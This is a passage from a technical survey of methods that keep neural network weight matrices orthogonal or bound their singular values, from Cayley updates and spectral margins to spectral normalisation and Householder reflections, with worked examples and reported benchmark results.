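U and V start out orthogonal, and every training step has to keep them so. Let Q stand for either U or V, G for the gradient of the loss with respect to Q, and η for the learning rate. The update is

A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ

Q_new = (I + ½ηA)⁻¹ (I − ½ηA) Q.

A is skew-symmetric, because transposing it swaps the two terms and so flips the sign. Let B = ½ηA and R = (I + B)⁻¹(I − B), which is the Cayley transform of B. The inverse always exists, since a skew-symmetric matrix has only imaginary eigenvalues and I + B therefore can't have an eigenvalue of zero. The transpose of R is (I + B)(I − B)⁻¹. All the factors in RᵀR are built from B alone, so they commute and cancel, which leaves RᵀR = I. Then

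Q_newᵀQ_new = QᵀRᵀRQ = QᵀQ = I.

Q stays orthogonal for any learning rate, but the loss is sure to fall only if the step is small. For a small step, R ≈ I − ηA, so Q changes by about −ηAQ and the loss changes by about −½η‖A‖², where ‖A‖ is the Frobenius norm. This decrease is zero only if A = 0, meaning no small rotation of Q would reduce the loss to first order.

For example, let Q be the 2×2 identity, η = 0.1, and suppose that the loss grows with the top-right entry of Q at rate 1. Then A = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], and the update gives

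Q_new ≈ [[0.995, −0.0998], [0.0998, 0.995]],

a rotation by 5.7°. The top-right entry has fallen, as it should. An ordinary gradient step would give [[1, −0.1], [0, 1]], which has a spectral norm of 1.051 after a single update.

Wisdom and colleagues used the complex version of this update. Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio (*Cheap Orthogonal Constraints in Neural Networks*, 2019) later identified both methods as Riemannian gradient descent, or gradient descent along a curved set, in which the Cayley formula approximates the exact path. The main extra computation is a matrix inverse for each factor at each training step, which takes on the order of n³ operations regardless of sequence length.

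Helfrich, Willmott and Ye (2017), in *Orthogonal Recurrent Neural Networks with Scaled Cayley Transform*, timed the method of Wisdom and colleagues on the digit task. With 512 units, it took 27.9 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 2.4 minutes for an ordinary recurrent network. Some of that gap is probably due to software, because the ordinary network used built-in TensorFlow routines.

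Helfrich and colleagues also found that rounding errors accumulate over many such multiplications, so W becomes less unitary during training. They avoided this by storing a skew-symmetric matrix and recomputing W from it at each step. Vorontsov and colleagues updated U and V by the same kind of repeated multiplication as Wisdom and colleagues, so the same drift would slightly loosen their limits on the singular values of W.

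### A band around 1

Vorontsov and colleagues kept each singular value s within a spectral margin m of 1 through the centred sigmoid

s = 2m(σ(p) − 0.5) + 1,

where σ is the sigmoid function. Setting m = 0 makes the network strictly orthogonal. They also tried margins of 10 and 100. At m = 100 the formula allows anything between −99 and 101, so the limit has almost no force. In the runs they describe as having no margin, they trained s directly.

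A narrow band slows training, so they compensated by dividing the learning rate for p by 2m. This completely cancels the effect of m with RMSprop, the optimiser in most of their experiments, because RMSprop divides each gradient by its recent size, which removes the other factor of 2m. That factor would remain with plain gradient descent.

### The memory tasks

For the copy task they used 128 hidden units and left out φ. At lengths of 200, 500 and 1,000, networks with wider margins trained faster. At 10,000, networks with margins above 0.001 all trained more slowly than the one with a margin of 0.001, and the network with directly trained singular values failed to learn. These results are plausible because, over 10,000 steps, a margin of 0.001 permits growth by a factor of about 22,000, while a margin of 0.01 permits about 10⁴³.

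Putting φ back made the copy task much harder. With tanh, even a length of 100 needed a penalty that encouraged orthogonality and thousands of epochs. Another choice of φ leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a slope α. With this φ, at m = 0.3 and length 1,000, the network solved the task when α was 1, which makes φ do nothing, but not when it was 0.7 or 0.5. When α was trained from a starting value of 0.7, it rose to 0.96. A φ that mixes pairs of units while preserving the vector's norm gave the same results as no φ.

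In the adding task, the input is a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 with two of them marked, and the network must output the sum of the marked pair. Always outputting 1 gives a mean squared error of 0.167. On sequences of length 1,000 with ReLU, the strictly orthogonal network and the network with no margin did not improve on this error in 2,000 epochs, while the networks with margins of 1, 10 and 100 did.

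The bound can't explain the result at m = 100, since 101¹⁰⁰⁰ is too large to be a useful limit. The sigmoid also changes the size of each training step, which may explain the result instead.

### Digits and text

The other tests used tanh activations, with 128 units for the digit tasks and 512 for the text task. In the text task, the network predicted each next character in sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. One version used sentences of up to 75 characters, which make up 23% of the data, and the other used sentences of up to 300, which cover over 99%. Vorontsov and colleagues measured the results in bits per character, where lower is better.

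| Margin m | Starting W | Ordered digits | Shuffled digits | Text, up to 75 | Text, up to 300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | orthogonal | 77.18% | 83.56% | 2.16 | 2.20 |
| 0.01 | orthogonal | 85.47% | 89.63% | 2.16 | 2.20 |
| 0.1 | orthogonal | 94.10% | 91.44% | 2.12 | 2.24 |
| 1 | orthogonal | 93.84% | 90.83% | 2.06 | 2.36 |
| none | orthogonal | 93.24% | 90.51% | 2.06 | 2.34 |
| none | random (Glorot) | 66.71% | 79.33% | 2.08 | 2.34 |
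| none | identity | 53.53% | 42.72% | 2.25 | 2.68 |
| LSTM | | 97.30% | 92.62% | 1.92 | 1.64 |

On digits, margins of 0.1 and above all gave about the same accuracy, and strict orthogonality did much worse. On text, a tight margin hurt performance on short sentences and improved it on long ones. Vorontsov and colleagues suggest that the text network first learns relations between neighbouring characters, because it has to give an answer at every step, and that staying near orthogonality then pushes it to use more distant characters. On long sentences, the LSTM was still far ahead of the networks with a tight margin.

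### Did the bound or the starting point do the work?

Vorontsov and colleagues tracked the singular values during training and found that they usually stayed well inside the band. The values reached its edge only when the learning rate was too large for training to converge. On the copy, adding and digit tasks, the singular values of orthogonally initialized networks stayed near 1 even without a limit.

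On digits, the starting matrix affected accuracy much more than the margin did. With no margin, an orthogonal start gave 93.24% on ordered pixels and a random start gave 66.71%, a difference of more than 26 points. The best margin added less than one point to the orthogonal result, and the table gives no spread across repeated runs, so that gain could be chance. This agrees with earlier work. *Recurrent Orthogonal Networks and Long-Memory Tasks* (2016) constructs explicit solutions to the copy and adding tasks, and Vorontsov and colleagues cite it for the benefit of starting from an orthogonal matrix.

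The limit did matter in two places. It made the copy task at length 10,000 learnable, and it improved the results on long sentences, where an orthogonal start gave the same result as a random one (2.34 bits) and the singular values drifted away from 1 when unconstrained. Replacing the band with a penalty on (s − 1)² also shows that some control is useful. On the copy task at length 200, training with this penalty quickly became unstable without a sigmoid on the singular values. With a sigmoid and m = 1, training became unstable only without any penalty.

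Much of the gap between m = 0 and m = 0.1 in their figures seems to come from tanh rather than from orthogonality. On both digit tasks the singular values drifted up to an average of about 1.05, which would offset the shrinking effect of tanh. When Vorontsov and colleagues multiplied the input to tanh by 1.05, the strictly orthogonal network nearly matched the best result. With the length-preserving function, the network did equally well at every margin on shuffled digits, scoring over 90%. So a network whose singular values were all equal could do about as well as one with a varied spectrum, if their shared value suited the nonlinearity.

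Results from later strictly orthogonal networks support this reading. With modReLU and 512 units, Helfrich and colleagues' network reached 98.5% on ordered digits, and Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio's reached 98.7%. Both reached 96.6% on shuffled digits. Size explains little of the difference from 77.18%, because Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio's network reached 98.0% with only 170 units. The learning rate for U and V may explain more. Vorontsov and colleagues set it to 10⁻⁶, a thousandth of the rate Wisdom and colleagues used for W, and at m = 0 W can change only through those slow updates.

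Kerg and colleagues, who included Vorontsov, argue that orthogonal networks store inputs well but perform poorly when they have to keep computing with them. They write W = P(Λ + T)Pᵀ. Here P is orthogonal, Λ consists of 2×2 blocks whose eigenvalues are held close to absolute value 1, and T is a freely trained triangular matrix. This allows temporary amplification and does not limit the singular values.

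Dobson and Ragni (2026), in *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, found another weakness by measuring how many independent directions of past input still affect the hidden state. In an orthogonal network with 200 units, this number levelled off well below 200 even though the gradients kept a stable size, because the effects of different inputs came to point in similar directions.

In Dobson and Ragni's tests, an orthogonal network did no better than guessing on the copy task at a delay of 250, and no better than always giving the same answer on the adding task at lengths of 100 and 250. The failure can't be general, because Wisdom and colleagues solved the copy task at a delay of 2,000 with a unitary W. Dobson and Ragni used ELU, a function that compresses negative numbers, and this may have contributed.

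Their own network solved both tasks with a fixed W that moves each block of eight numbers one place down the hidden state and drops the last block. The singular values of this W are all 1 or 0, so its norm is 1, but restricting the singular values to a narrow band around 1 would exclude it. The drawback of this W is that the hidden state grows with the length of the sequence.

### Why the band is not a Lipschitz guarantee

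The band does not make the network 1-Lipschitz, because its upper edge is 1 + m. With m = 0.01, a signal can grow by a factor of 1.64 over fifty layers, but over a thousand steps it can grow by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, or shrink to 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1/23,000, of its size. For the best digit network, with m = 0.1 and 784 steps, the upper limit is about 3 × 10³². The network's real sensitivity was surely far smaller, but a certificate based only on the parameterisation has to use this upper limit.

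Even m = 0 does not make the output 1-Lipschitz in the whole input sequence, because small changes at each step can add up in the hidden state. If W is orthogonal, φ is 1-Lipschitz and δₜ is the change to the input at step t, the final hidden state moves by at most ‖E‖₂ · (‖δ₁‖ + … + ‖δ_T‖). This is at most √T · ‖E‖₂ times the Euclidean norm of the whole change, or 28‖E‖₂ times that norm for a sequence of 784 pixels. A linear network with W = I reaches this limit when every step changes by the same amount in the direction that E stretches most.

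Shifting the band down to between 1 − 2m and 1 would stop W from stretching the hidden state. But it would also exclude the singular values of about 1.05 that the digit networks learned, which offset the shrinking caused by tanh.

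## 2016 to 2022: penalties, periodic projection and normalisation

A recurrent network has one recurrent matrix to keep orthogonal, but an image classifier can have a hundred or more weight matrices. Jia, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Deep Neural Networks*, trained a 20-layer classifier whose matrices stayed exactly orthogonal. Each training step took 0.203 seconds, compared with 0.070 for ordinary training, and most of the extra time went into making the matrices orthogonal again. Faster methods control the same singular values but let them exceed the limit, either between corrections or by a small amount throughout training.

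### Clipping the singular values once per epoch

Jia (2016), in *Improving training of deep neural networks via Singular Value Bounding*, trained W directly with ordinary gradient steps and periodically corrected its singular values. Training starts from matrices with orthonormal rows or columns. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), the program computes the SVD of every weight matrix, lowers any singular value above 1 + ε to 1 + ε, raises any below 1/(1 + ε) to that bound, and multiplies the three factors back together. On the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, in batches of 128, this happens every 391 steps, and Jia found the added time negligible.

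With ε = 0.5, the band runs from 0.667 to 1.5, so singular values of 1.8, 1.2 and 0.3 become 1.5, 1.2 and 0.667. Clipping is a projection because the clipped matrix is the closest to the original in Frobenius norm among all matrices with singular values in the band.

Immediately after a clip, the spectral norm is at most 1 + ε, but nothing limits it during the 391 steps before the next clip. A gradient step can raise the largest singular value by at most the spectral norm of the change it makes to W. With plain gradient descent, Jia's starting learning rate of 0.5 and gradients of norm 0.01, the largest singular value would grow by almost 2 over an epoch if every step pushed it the same way. The finished network's singular values are within the band because the last epoch also ends with a clip.

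That still gives a weak Lipschitz bound, because twenty layers at ε = 0.5 allow growth by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. Jia aimed to improve accuracy and did not try to certify anything.

Batch normalisation weakens the bound further through its scaling factors gᵢ, one for each output of a layer. Jia proved that if W has orthonormal rows, the singular values of the rescaled matrix are exactly |gᵢ|. He therefore added *bounded batch normalisation*, which computes the average α of a layer's factors and clips each factor to between α/(1 + ε̃) and α(1 + ε̃), where ε̃ is a second tolerance. This limits how unequally the layer stretches different directions. With ε = 0.5 and ε̃ = 1, the condition number of the combined layer is at most 2.25 × 4 = 9. But α is unconstrained, so the layer can still stretch its input by any amount, and the network has no Lipschitz bound known before training.

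Jia's error rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent, were:

| Network | Ordinary training | With clipping | With clipping and bounded batch normalisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 layers, plain | 9.21 | 8.03 | 7.85 |
| 38 layers, plain | 12.08 | 9.90 | 9.66 |
| 68 layers, residual | 6.22 | 5.79 | 5.49 |

The plain-network results with clipping are the best over several tolerances, so the gain looks somewhat larger than it would with a tolerance fixed in advance. The residual-network results use fixed tolerances and are averaged over five runs that varied by only 0.10 to 0.14 points, so that gain is unlikely to be chance.

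On CIFAR-100, both changes together lowered the error of a wide residual network from 19.92% to 17.47%. An even wider network reached 16.90%, compared with 17.18% for DenseNet, the best competing network at the time. However, it had almost four times as many parameters as DenseNet. On ImageNet the error fell only from 21.61% to 21.20%, less than Jia had expected.

Jia also compared the spectra of two 38-layer networks that started from orthogonal matrices. Ordinary training spread the singular values widely, while clipping kept them near 1. A nearly flat spectrum helps accuracy, but it is not required, since both networks classified reasonably well.

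### Should the band have any width?

Jia argues for a band rather than exact orthogonality by analysing networks without nonlinear functions. In such a network, the relation between inputs and correct outputs splits into independent directions, each with a strength s. To fit a direction, the L layers' singular values along it must multiply to s. If every singular value is 1, the product is 1 and the network can't fit any other strength. With a band, the product can reach (1 + ε)ᴸ. Fitting a strength of 10 over 20 layers takes an average singular value of 1.12, which ε = 0.2 allows. With ε = 0.05, the product over the same 20 layers can't exceed 2.65.

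The argument assumes that each layer's output directions line up with the next layer's input directions, but Jia acknowledges that gradient descent doesn't keep them lined up. The free scale α of batch normalisation also provides part of what the band is supposed to provide, since it can scale all directions together, though not one relative to another.

The theory in Jia and colleagues' 2019 paper points the other way. They bounded the gap between a network's error on its training data and its error on new data. The bound grows with

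δ = 2b · max(|∏σ_max − 1|, |∏σ_min − 1|),

where b is the greatest length of an input and the products run over the largest and smallest singular values of all the layers. δ is zero only if each layer's singular values are all equal and the layers' common values multiply to 1. Orthogonal matrices are the simplest case.

This result concerns the gap between the two errors, which can be small because a network fits its training data badly, so it does not settle the question in favour of equal singular values. It is also far too loose to explain the experiments. At the tolerance of 0.5 that the researchers used for most of their networks, 68 layers allow ∏σ_max to reach about 10¹². They defended the band on practical grounds, arguing that a better solution may lie just outside the set of orthogonal matrices, where strict training can't reach it.

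### Penalising the distance from orthogonality

Another way is to leave W unrestricted and add a penalty to the loss, λ‖WᵀW − I‖², with the Frobenius norm. *Parseval networks*, which Moustapha Cissé and colleagues introduced in 2017 to make classifiers more robust to adversarial examples, use this penalty in a particularly cheap form. After each ordinary gradient step, the program takes one small step down the slope of the penalty alone:

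W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

Substituting W = UΣVᵀ for a square matrix gives WᵀW − I = V(Σ² − I)Vᵀ, so the penalty is λ times the sum of (σᵢ² − 1)². The update leaves U and V alone and changes each singular value to σ + βσ(1 − σ²), so values above 1 fall and values between 0 and 1 rise. If W has more columns than rows, WᵀW can't equal I, but this only adds a constant to the penalty and doesn't affect the gradient.

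The singular values only approach 1, for two reasons. Close to 1, each update removes a fraction 2β of the remaining distance. With β = 0.01 the distance halves about every 34 steps and never reaches zero. More importantly, the task keeps pushing. Suppose that the loss falls at rate g as some singular value σ grows. Training with the penalty then settles where the two slopes cancel:

4λσ(σ² − 1) = g.

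With g = 0.01, σ settles at 1.012 when λ = 0.1 and at 1.19 when λ = 0.005. Jia and colleagues found these two values of λ best for accuracy, 0.1 for 20-layer networks and 0.005 for a 68-layer one. If every layer of the 68-layer network had a singular value of 1.19, the product of norms would exceed 100,000. A stronger penalty would keep σ closer to 1 but interfere more with the task.

The slope of the penalty is also zero at σ = 0, so the penalty does not help restore a direction that W has stopped transmitting.

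So the penalty doesn't guarantee any bound in advance. But a program can compute δ = ‖WᵀW − I‖₂ at any time, and the norm of W is then at most √(1 + δ), as for nearly orthogonal factors.

Jia and colleagues compared penalties, clipping and exact orthogonality on two 20-layer networks for CIFAR-10. One penalty uses the spectral norm of WᵀW − I, so at each step it corrects only the singular value whose square is furthest from 1.

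| Training | Error, plain network | Error, residual network | Seconds per step, plain network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 16.68% | 10.27% | 0.070 |
| Exactly orthogonal | 10.85% | 9.03% | 0.203 |
| Frobenius penalty | 10.39% | 8.91% | 0.093 |
| Spectral-norm penalty | 10.67% | 8.72% | 0.076 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.05 | 11.41% | 8.76% | 0.072 |

Training with exact orthogonality took almost three times as long as ordinary training and was no more accurate than the faster methods. The table has one result per setting, so the small differences among the four controlled methods aren't enough to rank them.

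The large gain over ordinary training on the plain network is misleading, because the same 20-layer design had reached 9.21% error with ordinary training in the 2016 paper, which is better than any of the controlled plain networks here. The researchers used a batch normalisation with a single scale for the whole layer, to make exact orthogonality meaningful, and started with a lower learning rate than in 2016.

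With standard batch normalisation, the 68-layer residual network's average error over five runs per method was 6.43% with ordinary training, 6.28% with the Frobenius penalty, and about 5.95% with either clipping or the spectral-norm penalty. On ImageNet, clipping together with bounded batch normalisation lowered the error of three large networks by 0.26 to 0.52 percentage points. The gain was larger when the researchers trained on a tenth or a fifth of the images, which fits their view that the constraint works mainly by preventing overfitting.

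All these experiments treat a convolutional layer's weights as one matrix with a row per filter. As Jia and colleagues note, the norm of that matrix is not the norm of the convolution, so even clipping the matrix's singular values exactly does not bound the layer's norm at 1 + ε.

### Dividing by an estimated norm

Takeru Miyato and colleagues published *spectral normalisation* in 2018. They developed it for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network, the generator, produces images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Training the two against each other is often unstable, and limiting the discriminator's Lipschitz constant helps stabilise it. Spectral normalisation does this by dividing each of the discriminator's weight matrices by an estimate of its spectral norm at every training step.

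The estimate comes from *power iteration*. The program stores a vector u of length 1 for each layer and computes

v = Wᵀu / ‖Wᵀu‖, then u = Wv / ‖Wv‖.

The estimate of the largest singular value is ‖Wv‖. Each round multiplies the component of u along the i-th output direction by σᵢ², then rescales u to length 1. The component with the largest singular value therefore grows relative to the others, and v turns towards the input direction that W stretches most. W changes little between training steps, so the program keeps u and does only one round per step, which takes two matrix-vector multiplications.

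Because v has length 1, ‖Wv‖ can't exceed the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. The estimate therefore approaches the true norm from below, and the divided matrix has a norm of 1 or slightly more. A robustness certificate that relies on the norm being at most 1 can therefore be invalid.

The error in power iteration's estimate depends on how close the leading singular values are. For the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1.9, starting from u = (0.6, 0.8), one round estimates the norm as 1.939, and dividing the matrix by that estimate leaves it with norm 1.031. After ten rounds, the norm of the divided matrix is still 1.010. If the second entry is 0.5 instead, two rounds give an estimate of 1.9996. Fifty layers with norms 3% above 1 could together stretch a vector by a factor of more than 4. Power iteration converges slowly when the spectrum is flat, and most of the methods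 in this section encourage a flat spectrum.

Dividing W by its largest singular value also rescales all the others, whereas clipping changes only those above the limit. Suppose W has singular values 4, 1 and 0.5 and the limit is 1. Dividing by 4 gives 1, 0.25 and 0.125, while clipping gives 1, 1 and 0.5. Division keeps the ratios between singular values, so if the largest one grows during training, the layer passes on less in every other direction. If the largest is already below 1, division raises every singular value, while clipping does nothing.

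### Controlling the whole spectrum in GANs

*On Computation and Generalization of GANs with Spectrum Control* (2018) puts the discriminator's weight matrices in SVD form so that training can adjust the singular values directly. To avoid the computation needed to keep U and V exactly orthogonal, the researchers trained them as ordinary matrices and added 10 times the squared Frobenius norms of UᵀU − I and VᵀV − I to the loss. Any multiplier from 1 to 100 gave similar results.

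With the singular values exposed, the researchers tried several ways of controlling them:

- They divided all the values by the largest, which is spectral normalisation without power iteration.
- They clipped each value to the range from 0 to 1 after every update.
- They penalised the logarithm of the product of the layers' norms, but only when that product exceeded 1, so that one layer could stretch if another shrank.
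- They combined division with a penalty of −log σ on every singular value. Its slope is −1/σ, so it pushes hardest on the smallest values and flattens the spectrum.
- They combined clipping with a penalty that pulls the values towards a chosen curve, which falls slowly from 1.

The main measure of quality was the inception score, which is high when a pretrained classifier classifies the generated images confidently and assigns them to many different classes. These are the average scores for a seven-layer convolutional discriminator, and each varied by 0.05 to 0.09.

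| Control of the discriminator's matrices | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orthogonality penalty on W | 7.31 | 8.77 |
| Spectral normalisation by power iteration | 7.39 | 8.83 |
| SVD form, division by the largest value | 7.35 | 8.69 |
| SVD form, clipping | 7.43 | 8.97 |
| SVD form, penalty on the product of norms | 7.43 | 8.99 |
| SVD form, clipping and target curve | 7.44 | 9.21 |
| SVD form, division and −log σ penalty | 7.48 | 9.25 |

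The differences on CIFAR-10 are within the noise. On STL-10, which has larger images, the two methods that shape the whole spectrum did clearly better than the rest. With a residual network as the discriminator, the −log σ penalty again beat power iteration on STL-10 (9.65 against 9.15) but did worse on CIFAR-10 (8.06 against 8.21). The researchers suggest that CIFAR-10 is too easy for the penalty to help.

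Dividing by the true norm did worse than dividing by the power-iteration estimate. The researchers attribute this to the flatter spectrum that the estimate produces. Power iteration underestimates the norm, so dividing by its estimate leaves the lower singular values larger than exact division would. If the researchers are right, spectral normalisation succeeded partly because its estimate of the norm was too low.

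The comparison with strict equality is less clear. The orthogonality penalty, which pushes all singular values towards 1, scored 8.77 on STL-10. Clipping in SVD form scored 8.97, although it also produced a spectrum with almost no decay. Discriminators with similar spectra can therefore perform differently, and some of the gain probably comes from training separate factors rather than from the final singular values.

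The penalties kept U and V nearly orthogonal. After 100,000 steps on CIFAR-10 with the target curve, the squared Frobenius errors were all below 0.0001, which puts δ below 0.01. By the earlier proof for nearly orthogonal factors, each layer's norm is then at most 1.01 times its largest entry in Σ. The measured norms were much closer than that, with a highest value of 1.0002. This guarantee holds only for the weights that were checked, and the next training step could break it.

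The paper also bounds how well a trained GAN matches the true distribution of images. For n training images and L layers with at most d units each, the error term grows like √(d²L/n) if every layer's largest singular value is at most 1. If the limit is instead 1 + r for some fixed r > 0, the term grows exponentially with depth. This result supports limiting the largest singular value but gives no reason to prefer any particular distribution of the smaller ones.

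### Soft SVD in models of physical systems

Engineers often need a model that predicts how a machine will behave from measurements and control inputs. A *neural state-space model* keeps a hidden state x and updates it at each time step, for example by

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ) + g(uₜ),

where u holds the control inputs and f and g are neural networks or plain matrices. Another map turns x into predicted measurements. Someone may run the model for thousands of steps from one starting point, so it faces the same danger of exploding values as a recurrent network.

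Skomski, Drgoňa and Tuor (2020), in *Automating Discovery of Physics-Informed Neural State Space Models via Learning and Evolution*, limited this growth by using the SVD form with a sigmoid that keeps every singular value between two chosen limits, λ_min and λ_max. They knew of Zhang and colleagues' Householder version, which keeps U and V exactly orthogonal, but proposed *soft SVD* as an alternative that takes less computation. It starts U and V as random orthogonal matrices and then uses a penalty to keep them orthogonal. The norm of a soft SVD matrix is at most (1 + δ)λ_max, where δ measures how far U and V are from orthogonal. They did not report δ for the trained models, so the actual limit is unknown. They also allowed λ_max to be as high as 1.2, at which a matrix can make the state grow even if U and V are exactly orthogonal.

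They searched automatically through billions of designs for models of three systems: an aerodynamic body, a chemical reactor with a stirrer, and a pair of connected water tanks. Each design could use plain matrices, soft SVD or other structured types. The results were mixed:

- For the tanks, the best designs used plain matrices.
- For the reactor, the best design with plain matrices had a test error of 0.0080, and the best one from a larger search space, which used soft SVD for the state update and the output, had 0.0112.
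- For the aerodynamic body, the most accurate design used soft SVD only for the control inputs.

These designs differ in many other ways, so comparing their errors doesn't isolate the effect of soft SVD. Across all the random designs, structured matrices gave more consistent results, but plain matrices often did just as well.

In 2021 Skomski and colleagues compared the two SVD versions, soft and exactly orthogonal, and tested at least 500 configurations on each of the same three systems. The best models of the reactor and the tanks again used plain matrices. The best model of the aerodynamic body used the exactly orthogonal version, with singular values between 0.4 and 0.7.

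They then retrained the best-performing designs ten times with individual constraints removed. For the aerodynamic body, replacing the bounded matrices with plain ones raised the error about as much as removing all the constraints. This is the best evidence in their work that the bound itself helps, but it comes from one system with only 501 measurements, a third of them used for training. A restriction is most likely to prevent overfitting when there is so little data.

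The limit of 0.7 also doesn't bound that model, because its network is residual and the combined linear map of each layer can have a norm of up to 1.7.

Later work suggests that other design choices matter much more. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Nonlinear System Identification* (Rahman, Drgoňa and colleagues, 2022) compared state-space models, which had soft SVD as an option, with models that learn a differential equation and solve it numerically. Across eight systems, the differential equation models had prediction errors 100 to 1,000 times smaller, without any limit on singular values. The paper did not report soft SVD separately from plain matrices, so the comparison shows only that the state-space models were still far less accurate with soft SVD available.

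### Stability does not require a norm below 1

For a linear model xₜ₊₁ = Wxₜ, a spectral norm below 1 is enough for stability, meaning every starting state decays to zero. If ‖W‖₂ = c < 1, then after k steps the state is at most cᵏ times its original length. The eigenvalues also lie inside the unit circle, because an eigenvector x with Wx = λx gives |λ|‖x‖ = ‖Wx‖ ≤ c‖x‖.

The converse is false. The matrix

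A = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]]

has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5. Its singular values have a product of 0.25 and squares that sum to 4.5, which gives 2.12 and 0.118. Its norm is therefore more than twice the limit of 1. Yet its powers are

Aᵏ = [[0.5ᵏ, 4k · 0.5ᵏ], [0, 0.5ᵏ]],

and they shrink to zero. Starting from (0, 1), the state goes to (2, 0.5), then (2, 0.25), then (1.5, 0.125), and after ten steps its length is about 0.04. It doubles before it decays. A limit of 1 on the singular values excludes this matrix, although physical systems often behave in this way.

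In a linear model with a hidden state, the exclusion is less restrictive than it seems, because the units of the hidden state are arbitrary. If the model stores ten times the second coordinate, A becomes [[0.5, 0.2], [0, 0.5]], which has norm 0.61. The output map can undo the change of units, so the predictions are the same. Every stable linear system has some choice of hidden coordinates in which its norm is below 1. Limiting the norm of the output map as well would remove this flexibility, because the output map has to be free to stretch the hidden state.

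An advantage of limiting the norm rather than the eigenvalues is that the limit still holds when layers are composed. Skomski and colleagues plotted the eigenvalues of their trained state matrices. All the eigenvalues of the best constrained models lay inside the unit circle, while some from the unconstrained models lay outside. The researchers suggested that combining stable parts gives a stable whole, and left the proof to future work. Limiting the eigenvalues isn't enough to prove this, because A and its transpose both have eigenvalues of 0.5 but their product AAᵀ has an eigenvalue of 4.49. A two-layer linear network made from them would therefore explode. Keeping the norms below 1 is enough, by the product bound.

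### What each method guarantees during training

The computation figures given as times or percentages come from the 20-layer networks of Jia and colleagues. The last two rows include the parameterisations from the earlier sections for comparison.

| Method | Guarantee on the norm | Extra cost per training step | Freedom left to the singular values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty on WᵀW − I | None in advance; at most √(1 + δ) once someone has measured δ | One product WᵀW per layer; 12% to 32% more time | Any value, with a pull towards 1 |
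| Singular Value Bounding | At most 1 + ε just after each clip, none in between | One SVD per layer per epoch; about 2% more time | Any value from 1/(1 + ε) to 1 + ε after a clip |
| Spectral normalisation by power iteration | Close to 1 but never below it, with an unknown excess | Two matrix-vector products per layer | Largest near 1, ratios free |
| SVD form with penalised U and V | At most (1 + δ) times the limit, where δ can change at every step | Products for UΣVᵀ, UᵀU and VᵀV | Any value within the chosen limits |
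| SVD form with exactly orthogonal U and V | At most the limit at every step, apart from rounding | Construction or update of two orthogonal factors per layer | Any value within the chosen limits |
| Exactly orthogonal W | Exactly 1 at every step, apart from rounding | Almost three times the time of ordinary training | None |

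## 2018 to 2020: building the orthogonal factors from Householder reflections

The SVD form requires U and V to stay orthogonal. Maintaining this with an SVD or a Cayley update takes on the order of n³ operations for a layer with n inputs and n outputs, while multiplying a batch of B input vectors by W takes on the order of Bn². With n = 1,024 and B = 32, n³ is 32 times Bn², so enforcing the constraint can take far more computation than applying the layer.

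The cubic term matters less the more often each training step uses the matrix. *Efficient Orthogonal Parametrisation of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Householder Reflections* (Mhammedi, Hellicar and colleagues, 2016) compared two cases. A recurrent network that reads B sequences of T steps multiplies by the same W at every step, so a training step takes on the order of BTn² + n³ operations, and the cubic term hardly matters if BT is much larger than n. A network of L separate layers needs BLn² + Ln³, and B is rarely much larger than n, so the cubic term usually does matter.

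Mhammedi and colleagues avoided the cubic term by building their orthogonal matrix from Householder reflections. Zhang and colleagues then built both orthogonal factors of the SVD form this way.

### A single reflection

Any nonzero vector v defines the reflection H = I − 2vvᵀ/‖v‖². For v = (1, −2), ‖v‖² = 5 and

H = [[0.6, 0.8], [0.8, −0.6]].

This matrix sends v to −v and leaves the perpendicular vector (2, 1) unchanged. It sends (5, 0) to (3, 4), which also has length 5. Reflecting twice brings every vector back, so H² = I, and since H is symmetric, HᵀH = I too.

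A program never needs to write H out, because

Hx = x − 2(vᵀx/‖v‖²)v.

This takes one inner product and one vector subtraction, or about 4n operations, compared with about 2n² for multiplying by a full matrix.

Training can change v freely. Suppose the loss is the first coordinate of H(5, 0), which is now 3. The gradient for v is (−3.2, −1.6), so a step with learning rate 0.1 moves v to (1.32, −1.84). The new reflection sends (5, 0) to (1.60, 4.74), which lowers the loss to 1.60 and keeps the output's length at 5. Each reflection preserves lengths, so a product of reflections does too, and it remains orthogonal after any gradient step that leaves every reflection's vector nonzero.

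Plain gradient descent can't shrink v to zero. Rescaling v doesn't change H, so the gradient is always perpendicular to v, and a perpendicular step makes v longer. As v grows, it also turns more slowly, which reduces the effective learning rate.

### Why n reflections reach every orthogonal matrix

The proof follows the steps of QR factorisation, which writes a matrix as an orthogonal matrix times an upper triangular one. Let Q be any n×n orthogonal matrix, q its first column and e₁ = (1, 0, …, 0). Both vectors have length 1, so the reflection defined by q − e₁ swaps them. Multiplying Q by this reflection therefore gives an orthogonal matrix whose first column is e₁. The first row of this matrix also has length 1 and starts with a 1, so its other entries are zero.

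An orthogonal block of size n − 1 remains. The same step works on that block with a vector of n − 1 entries, which the program pads with a leading zero. If a column is already in place, the step needs no reflection. After n − 1 steps only the bottom-right entry is left, and it must be 1 or −1. If it is −1, one more reflection flips the last coordinate. Together the reflections turn Q into the identity, and since each one is its own inverse, Q is their product in reverse order.

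The quarter turn Q = [[0, −1], [1, 0]] has first column (0, 1). The vector (−1, 1) gives the reflection [[0, 1], [1, 0]], which turns Q into [[1, 0], [0, −1]]. A second reflection changes the sign of the −1, so the quarter turn is the product of the two reflections.

The optional last flip lets the product have determinant 1 or −1. Without it, the number of reflections fixes the determinant. Mhammedi and colleagues noted, for example, that no product of exactly two reflections equals [[1, 0], [0, −1]]. They replaced the last reflection with a trained sign, which the program reset to 1 or −1 after every update. This sign probably never changed in practice, because a single update would have had to move it from 1 to 0 or below. Their optimiser, Adam, moves a number by roughly the learning rate at each update, and the learning rate was 0.001 in the experiment that used all n vectors.

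### Spectral-RNN

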